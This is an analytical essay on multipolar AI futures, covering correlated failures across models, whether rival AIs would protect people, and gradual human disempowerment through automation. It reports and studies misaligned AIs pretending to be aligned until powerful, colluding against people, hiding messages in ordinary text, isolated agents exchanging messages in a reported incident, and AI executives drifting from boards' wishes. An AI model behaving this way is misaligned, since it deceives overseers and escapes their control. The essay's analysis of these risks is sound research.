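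Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi made a more general call for AI to remain under human control.

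These talks show that rivals can agree when both fear the same accident. They are weak evidence that the two countries could agree to limit their power or to merge. Each country gives up little by keeping a person involved in military decisions, and neither has a clear way to check whether the other does it. They would give up much more by limiting AI research, and each would worry that the other was cheating. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. China objected, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

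## Whether several AIs would protect people from one another

If some powerful AIs are misaligned, an aligned AI might defend people, and the misaligned ones might hold one another back. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer multipolar outcomes mainly for these reasons. They begin by supposing that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is on people's side. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people are almost certain to have some powerful advocates.

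An advocate helps people only if it is strong enough to protect them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say people may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs are aligned, but they don't say how many that is.

### The thought experiment with ten AIs

Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that none is aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one aligned AI is enough to protect people, they are safe in 65% of cases, compared with 10% if there is a single AI. If two aligned AIs are needed, people are safe in 26% of cases. If three are needed, the figure is 7%, which is worse than with a single AI, and if half must be aligned, it is about 0.2%.

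Having more AIs doesn't necessarily help. In a large population, the aligned share will be close to 10%, so safety depends on whether that share is enough to protect people. With a hundred AIs, people are safe in about 98% of cases if at least one in twenty must be aligned, but in only 0.2% if at least one in five must be.

The requirement could be even stricter. If a single misaligned AI could kill everyone before the others stopped it, all ten would have to be aligned, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

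These figures also assume that whether one AI is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If a single fault would affect either all ten AIs or none, they are all aligned or all misaligned, and people are back to a 10% chance however many aligned AIs they need. For a case in between, suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time, and a 20% chance that it is manageable and each AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. Each AI still has a 10% chance overall, but the chances are no longer independent.

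| How the ten AIs' chances are related | Safe if one must be aligned | Safe if two must be | Safe if half must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 26% | 0.2% |
| All depend on how hard alignment is | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| All share one fault or none | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared faults are bad for people if one aligned AI is enough to protect them. If half the AIs must be aligned, shared faults are good for people, because that many are likely to be aligned only if they succeed together. This affects whether developers should all use the same alignment method. If ten developers each try their own method with a 10% chance of success, people have at most a 65% chance of safety, which is the chance that at least one method works. A shared method with a 70% chance of success would be better, even though all ten AIs would fail together if it failed.

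Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that if AIs kept fighting one another, people might do better to take a one-time risk on a single AI. For example, if each decade brought a 20% chance of a war that killed everyone, an initial 65% chance of safety would fall below 10% after nine decades.

### Whether the faults would be independent

AIs from different developers could have the same faults because the developers build them in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI to write and test software, notes that developers train on overlapping public text and evaluate their models on the same tests. Some also start from the same base model, or train a model on another model's output (distillation). The paper therefore treats the fact that two models come from different companies as weak evidence that they will fail independently.

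Developers also use similar alignment methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and easy to add to current training: rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, rewarding it for answers that another AI prefers, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that these three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three might fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. The analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. But if it is right, ten developers who relied on these methods might all fail to align their models for the same reason, even if they shared no code.

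Researchers can't yet measure whether powerful AIs would share misaligned goals, but they can measure whether current models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both chose a wrong answer, they chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that the most powerful AIs might be the least independent.

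The 60% figure is useful because it counts identical mistakes. Two AIs misaligned in the same way might work together, whereas two misaligned in different ways might become rivals.

Other studies find that failures overlap, though they disagree about how much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini give probabilities for 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because an error here is the difference between the forecast and what happened. If every model gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared systems from six laboratories on 41 questions and found an average correlation of 0.43 under one way of grading the answers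 and 0.21 under another.

Software written by different models also tends to fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the overlap was greatest on unusual inputs. If the same is true of alignment, AIs might be most likely to fail together in unfamiliar situations, such as a takeover. However, some pairs of models overlapped much less than others, so choosing models carefully could help.

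Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to identify such pairs in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar two models' responses were by compressing them together, since text with shared patterns compresses better. They also checked how often the models chose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this agreement fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences between models seem to reduce shared failure, but even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

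The main challenge to these findings comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they also found that this correction can hide real similarity, because if all the models in a study share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. On one of their two datasets, they could not tell which explanation was right. On the other, which had a wider range of models, some agreement remained that seemed to follow model families and developers.

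Which explanation is right doesn't much matter for the thought experiment. If every developer fails, people have no aligned AIs, whether the cause is that alignment is hard or that every developer copied the same mistake. This is the situation in the middle row of the table. The explanation matters more if people hope that misaligned AIs will restrain one another, because developers who fail separately may produce AIs with different aims, while a copied mistake may give all the AIs the same aim.

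### Whether one aligned AI would be enough

Even if one of the AIs is aligned, people may not know which one to trust. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) studied a much simpler version of this problem, with seven models from five developers answering 555 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 99.8% of the questions, but the most common answer was right on only 88.6%, below the best single model's 95.3%. Several models making the same mistake could outvote the ones that were right.

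Across the seven models that Nee and colleagues studied, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.285. They estimate the equivalent number of independent models as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of models and *ρ* is the correlation. This gives about 2.6 for the seven models. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the estimate above about 3.5.

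Giving more weight to models that had been reliable on other questions raised accuracy to 96.2%. People might likewise trust the powerful AIs with the best records. But a misaligned AI could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, so its record might be as good as an aligned AI's.

Besides giving good advice, a lone aligned AI would need enough computing power and other resources to defend people against nine other AIs without becoming so weak that the others could overrule it. If it had a tenth of the AIs' total resources and the other nine worked together, it would probably fail. It would have a much better chance if the nine were divided.

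### Rivals that restrain one another

People might still have some protection if every AI is misaligned, provided the AIs have different aims. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that attempts to exterminate people would be less likely to succeed in a world with several AIs, because rivals might interfere. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would have a reason to prevent their extinction if it thought its rivals would gain more from it than it would.

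Whether several AIs would protect people from one another depends on how the AIs would divide the gains. Suppose there are ten AIs, and getting rid of people would free resources worth 10. If one AI would take them all, the other nine have a reason to stop it, but if each would take 1, none has that reason. And an AI that keeps people alive only to deny resources to a rival has no reason to give people any influence.

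Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. Suppose two AIs have 48% and 47% of the world's power and people have the other 5%. Either AI would have a majority with people's support. An AI might also keep more of the gains by working with people than with the other AI, since people might settle for a tenth and the other AI would expect about half.

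But the two AIs could make a deal with each other instead. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 30. An AI that allied with people, won the war and gave them 10 would keep 60. If it could get 50 by making peace with its rival, it would need to be about 83% sure of winning for the alliance with people to be the better choice. People's 5% must also be something the AIs can't easily seize or replace. If people's power came from running the power stations and chip factories, it would shrink as AIs learned to run these themselves.

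### AIs that combine against people

Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, argues that people could not expect to play misaligned AIs off against one another, even if the AIs were hostile to each other. His main reason is that the AIs would communicate with each other much better than with people. They could exchange many offers in the time it took people to make one, so each new version of a deal would tend to favour the AIs over people a little more.

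He compares people to a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two rival colonial powers. The tribe's leader offers to help one side trap the other. But the two powers meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and each soon realises what the leader is doing. The side that would have been trapped then makes a better offer than the tribe can, and the two powers agree to exploit the tribe together.

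Ruthenis also describes more speculative ways for AIs to cooperate. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that they could predict one another's choices and make the same choice without communicating. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they would invent the same alibi in separate cells. A third criminal whom they don't know would be left out, even if they meant him no harm. The AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text, or inspect one another's code and build a common successor. People couldn't join an agreement to build a successor, because they wouldn't know how to specify their own values or check that the successor had them. If they could do both, they could already have built an aligned AI.

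The argument from similar reasoning is the weakest of these. Good reasoners may reach the same beliefs about the world and still want different things, and an AI that can predict its rival very well might predict a betrayal. Ruthenis thinks AIs would see that they all do better by keeping their agreements, but this would require each to be confident that the others reason almost exactly as it does. His argument about communication requires only that AIs deal with one another faster and more accurately than they deal with people, which seems likely.

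One reader replied that Ruthenis had left out partly aligned AIs, which share some concern for people and could form a coalition around it. The misaligned AIs might then form a weaker coalition against them. The reader compared this to the Second World War, in which the Axis powers were allies of convenience who would probably have fought one another if they had won. But Ruthenis was considering a world where none of the AIs can be relied on to be aligned. The reply applies only if some partly aligned AIs exist and have enough power, so both questions from the thought experiment still need answers.

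The same reader said that colonial powers had in fact fought each other constantly, and that native peoples had sided with one or another. The reader thought the choice of ally mattered and that the Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides. The United States expelled most of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s, so they are not a reassuring example. The history suggests that rivalry between stronger powers can give a weaker group time and some room to bargain, but this may end when one power wins or the rivals settle their differences.

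Another reader thought developers could prevent collusion by having each AI handle one request, forget it and start the next. Such an AI can't build a relationship with another AI or keep a bargain over time, and it might not know whether anyone was watching. This could work for many tasks, but developers have strong commercial reasons to build AIs that remember earlier work and communicate with one another. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged messages.

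That incident involved agents from a single company, so it is only weak evidence about whether AIs from rival developers, with different goals, would collude against people. Dung and Mai treat collusion as a hypothesised weakness of alignment methods that use one AI to train or check another. Collusion is a serious enough possibility that people shouldn't rely on AIs to report one another, but there is too little evidence to say how likely it is.

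### Ten developers may provide only two chances

Many developers can provide this kind of protection only if their AIs differ in the relevant ways and become powerful at about the same time. Suppose ten companies are building powerful AI, and each has a 10% chance of producing an aligned one. Six finish so late that the first AI can disable their systems before they can resist. Three of the other four used the same training method, so their AIs will all be aligned or all be misaligned. That leaves two independent chances of an aligned AI, and the probability of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the leader finishes early enough to disable the other nine, the probability is 10%.

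Followers may find it hard to stay close to the leader in capability and still differ from it. The fastest ways to catch up are to copy the leader's methods, train on its models' output or steal its weights, but each of these could also reproduce the leader's faults.

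## How people can lose out when no one wins

People could lose most of their income and influence even if every developer builds an aligned AI, each AI does what its owner asks, none attacks anyone, and no centre of power can overrule the others. AIs could do people's work for less, and anyone who kept employing or consulting people might fall behind competitors who used AIs instead.

### Wages, capital and population

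Bostrom examines this possibility in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, starting with wages. He assumes that cheap machines, either AIs or software copies of human brains, can replace human workers. He also assumes that these machines arrive quickly, that governments regulate them little, and that property rights are secure.

Wages would then fall to about the cost of running a machine that does the same work. If an AI accountant costs 50 cents an hour to run, no employer has a reason to pay a person much more, even if a person can't live on that. Until now machines have mostly raised wages, because workers produce more with machines than without them. Bostrom compares people to horses, which became more valuable when they pulled ploughs and carriages and much less valuable when tractors and cars replaced them.

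The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to stay economically valuable. He thinks the wealthy will employ others as coaches, companions and personal servants, and he points out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. He is right about trade, but the gain may be tiny. A human accountant might find work at 50 cents an hour and still starve. Wages should fall less in jobs where customers want a human.

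The income that workers lose would go to the owners of capital, which includes the AIs and the computers they run on. Total income would be very large, so even a modest shareholding might support someone comfortably. People who owned nothing would depend on charity or redistribution, though a small fraction of other people's wealth might be enough to support them. Secure property rights would protect a pensioner's shares from a powerful company, but they would also let the company's owners keep everything they earn.

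If digital minds are easy to copy and every new one can claim resources from a common pool, the population will tend to grow until there is only just enough for each, because the minds that copy themselves most become the most common. Suppose a pool can support a million minds and a thousand exist. If their number doubles every month, they reach the limit in about ten months, whereas a human population that doubled every 25 years would take about 250 years. If people and digital minds received an equal basic income from the pool, each share would shrink with every copy.

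Bostrom's chapter suggests that making parents provide for their offspring from their own resources could prevent this. A single pole could impose this rule everywhere. With several poles, each could protect its own pool, but a pole that allowed unlimited copying might soon have far more workers than its rivals.

### How fast a small share can grow

If AI-run firms grow much faster than firms run by people, they can go from a small share of the world's output to more than half of it within a decade. Suppose AI-run firms start with 10% of output and grow by 30% a year, while firms run by people start with 90% and grow by 3%. If total output starts at 100, then after ten years the AI-run firms produce about 138 and the other firms about 121, which gives the AI-run firms a 53% share.

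A tax could slow this down. If it halved the AI-run firms' growth and left the other firms unaffected, the shares would be as follows.

| Growth of AI-run firms | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 53% | 92% |
| 15% a year, after the tax | 25% | 50% |
| 3% a year, like other firms | 10% | 10% |

The tax doubles the time AI-run firms need to reach half the economy, but their share keeps rising unless the growth rates become equal. A law requiring a person to approve every large decision might equalize the rates by making AI-run firms as slow as the others. But most of the extra output would be lost, and firms might move to a country without the law.

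The table shows who runs production, which can differ from who owns the firms. If everyone held shares in the AI-run firms, everyone could benefit from their growth, and the same percentages could be much less alarming. One proposal would have the government buy each citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18 and prevent them from selling it right away. But shares protect people only as long as the firms pay dividends and someone can make them do so.

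### Companies that nobody can stop

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how owners could lose that power. In its first story, several companies sell software that advises managers. The advice is so good that managers let the software direct their staff, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, until the group can make almost anything without outside help. Critch calls this network the "production web". Its companies replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages, and sell people many goods at very low prices.

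Oversight weakens as the companies speed up. They stop using banks because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators with no useful payment records. Competition law offers little help because it targets harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone sees the danger, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies keep producing until they exhaust things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and nobody can survive.

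Critch then changes the details. Software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate and keep the companies as customers. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries then have to do the same or lose influence. In a much faster version, automated organisations win people over with free houses and favourable news. Three of these organisations later divide the earth among themselves to avoid a conflict, and begin to cover it with factories.

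All these stories end the same way, which is why Critch thinks it can be a mistake to look for a culprit. Each involves what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues even if something disrupts part of it and doesn't depend on who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that in such cases we may learn more from the structure of a market than from the choices of particular firms, for instance by asking whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators.

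In the production web, competition keeps the process going because a company that refuses to automate loses customers to one that does. Critch therefore recommends both reducing the pressure to compete and building AIs that care about keeping people in control. He considers both valuable, and arguably necessary.

### Would aligned AIs let this happen?

In a discussion of the stories, Paul Christiano objected that the AIs in them are simply misaligned. Shareholders want to stay alive and enjoy their profits. An aligned AI in charge of a company would tell its board where things were heading and hand over the company's resources when the owners asked for them. If food were running out, it would work as hard to secure food as to secure electricity for the factories.

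Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy is 10,000 times as large, that owner's share will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the fall is closer to a third. In both cases the owner is still thousands of times richer than before. In the growth example, an AI-run firm that spent a twentieth of its returns on people, and so grew by 28.5% a year instead of 30%, would be only 11% smaller after ten years. The large gap in that example comes from having people run the firms, and owners could avoid it by letting an aligned AI run them instead.

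Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none wants to do so alone, and competition law might stop them from agreeing to it.

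Small departures from what owners want could add up. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what they cared about, and these losses compounded, only about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions. This assumes that the errors all push in the same direction and nobody corrects them. Christiano would call an AI clearly misaligned if it kept its board happy while drifting this far from what the board wanted.

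Christiano and Critch therefore disagree partly about a word, but their disagreement affects what researchers should do. If Christiano is right, the best remedy is to build AIs that owners can trust without constant checking. Critch thinks an extra researcher could do more good by helping companies and countries reach agreements, because companies already have strong reasons to make AIs that do what the companies want.

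Another participant thought governments would step in, because a few of them control a large part of the world economy and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that unrestrained competition was about to kill them. Critch feared that the change might be too subtle to cause alarm. People who cared mainly about production could slowly gain influence in one country and make it more productive, and rival countries would copy it. Christiano asked why those people would do better than others who cared about human welfare and invested just as much. Critch suggested that the most automated parts of each economy might be especially good at making deals with one another. This part of his case seems weak, because a firm gains little by sharing its best methods with a foreign rival, even if both want to produce more.

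In a personal estimate from 2021, Critch put the chance of such a race between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power. His stories show how owners might knowingly accept worse oversight, but for everyone to die, their AIs would also have to keep using up food and water that the owners plainly needed.

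### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this concern from companies to the rest of society. It argues that our institutions serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. Voters, consumers and workers influence institutions deliberately, through elections, boycotts and strikes. But institutions also have to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human work.

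In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. A worker can buy coffee because other people want what the worker produces. If AI replaces that work, the worker loses the wages and the influence they gave over what the economy makes. Companies would have many reasons to switch to AIs, which can work without rest, which developers can copy far faster than anyone can train a person, and which employers don't have to pay a minimum wage. People who expect AI to take a job may also stop training for it, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

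Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the growth example, people's firms produce 34% more after ten years, but their share of the economy falls from 90% to 47%. People who depended on those firms would have become richer but lost relative influence. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

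Culture has also depended on people. Ideas spread only when people believed them and passed them on, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AIs create and spread ideas, one that is terrible for people might survive. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, news outlets wrote about it, and this writing became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character with little prompting.

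Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil can often be less responsive to their citizens, and one funded by taxes on AI companies might be too. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI security force might always obey. It might also predict protests and stop them before they begin.

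People might hope to use the economy, the state or culture to fix a problem in one of the others, but all three become weaker remedies as they depend less on people. If wages disappear, for example, the government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people who discuss the problem keep passing it from the economy to the state, from the state to culture, and back again, with answers that each sound reasonable on their own.

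### Who would lose power?

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes that all people would lose power in this way. It agrees that human wages would end but points out that people would still own capital. If AIs can't own anything, all income goes to people. Even if AIs earned wages, rapid copying could push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, much as in Bostrom's account of population. Governments could also tax AI incomes at more than 50%. There would be great inequality among people, but some of them would still be in charge.

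David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical reason for doubt in an interview published by Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. This warning applies more to someone whose wealth is a house or a farm than to someone who owns shares in the companies that build the AI, though most people own few or no such shares.

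The same essay argues that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies are unlikely to let competition strip them of power. Aligned AIs would warn them truthfully, and they would be few enough to make a deal. The essay's guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. This guess comes from rough notes, but the argument about leaders is strong.

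Kulveit responds to people who expect aligned AI to solve the problem by asking whose wishes it will be aligned with. Powerful companies and governments will probably build the most capable AIs, and weaker AIs will already have changed those institutions, so ordinary people can't assume that the most capable AIs will represent them. But this argument doesn't explain why the people who run those institutions would lose out too, so it supports the fear of concentrated power more than the fear that all people will lose power.

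According to the essay, the larger fear is most plausible if about twenty companies sell AIs that don't seek power but flatter their users and play down long-term risks. In this scenario, people prefer these AIs to more truthful ones and adopt ideas that justify their choice, such as the belief that AIs may as well spend resources on whatever they like. Those who object start fewer AI companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. The AIs are slightly misaligned, and people let the problem grow because admitting it would be unpleasant. The essay argues that alignment would probably not stay at this middling level for long, because millions of AIs could work on improving it.

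*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions are now aligned enough with people's interests for people to correct them. If we overestimate that alignment, remedies that rely on it may fail. The essay also discusses a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate to AI because they are less efficient than it is, then lose their own skills and become less able to resist. If Sahoo is right, waiting until the problem is obvious could be a mistake, even though a gradual process seems to leave plenty of time.

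### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat the public as almost passive. They describe many ways one loss of influence can lead to another, but hardly any in which people react and slow the process down. Jedlička thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did so in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules about AI. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may also be highly skilled, which could make them better at organising than earlier protesters.

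People might react before AI has had most of its effects. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. For example, if voters became convinced that AI would soon take their jobs, they might elect a government that restricted it before that happened. A prediction of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it. Reactions would also differ between countries. Jedlička suggests that worker protections could soften the shock in the European Union, while the Chinese government could control both the technology and public debate about it.

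Kulveit and colleagues had already partly answered this by arguing that an AI security force could make protest ineffective. Jedlička thinks they rely on this too quickly, but accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Timing seems to matter most. Screenwriters can win concessions by striking because studios need scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the same strike would do the studios little harm. People can therefore resist most effectively early on, though they may have less reason to then than later.

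A country that restricts automation might show others that people can live well without it, but it might also lose business to less cautious neighbours, as strict countries do in Critch's stories. Which is more likely depends on how large the economic advantage of automation turns out to be.

### Evidence of pressure to automate

AI companies are a natural place to look for such pressure because they compete intensely and have the best access to AI. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge has risen sharply, and so has the share of research computing power that OpenAI gives its internal coding AI. These increases suggest that both companies are giving more work to AI.

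These rises don't show that the companies had to use AI. A company might use it because it saves money or its staff enjoy it, even without a serious rival. AI developers are also unusual, and a hospital or a building firm may find much less for AI to do. Most importantly, writing code is different from deciding what the company should do. Both measures reflect how much work people hand over, but they are weak evidence of how much control people lose.

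Companies also sometimes withhold abilities that many customers would presumably pay for, as OpenAI did at first with Astra's most advanced computer security abilities, which it kept from most customers. Job losses are also an uncertain guide to AI's effects, since Jedlička notes that layoffs blamed on AI may have other causes, such as bad business decisions.

Researchers could get better evidence by tracking who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AIs mostly make and how much money AIs spend without supervision. To test whether competition is responsible, researchers could compare similar companies that face many rivals with ones that face few. If the companies with many rivals dropped human checks sooner, and those that kept the checks lost customers, Critch's account would look much stronger.

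### What a single pole could change

A single centre of power could stop this kind of competition by making everyone follow the same rules. It could tax every AI-run firm, limit copying and require human approval for important decisions, and no company could escape these rules by moving abroad. Critch thinks factories that build more factories may be more likely to spread under several powers than under one, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

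But a single pole would do these things only if it wanted to, and nothing could check it if it didn't. It might let companies under its control compete as fiercely as before. It might also have as little need for people as rival states would. Competition between countries once gave people some leverage, because governments that wanted large armies and productive workers had reason to treat their people well. AI soldiers and workers would remove that leverage whether there was one pole or many. With several poles, people might at least be able to move to a country that treated them better, if that country would admit them.

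Several poles could also agree to limit automation, as they might agree to avoid war. But even a small power could profit by refusing. If a country with 10% of the world's output grew by 30% a year while the others held themselves to 3%, it would produce more than half of the total after ten years. The others would need to detect its refusal and use sanctions or other penalties to slow its growth while it was still small.
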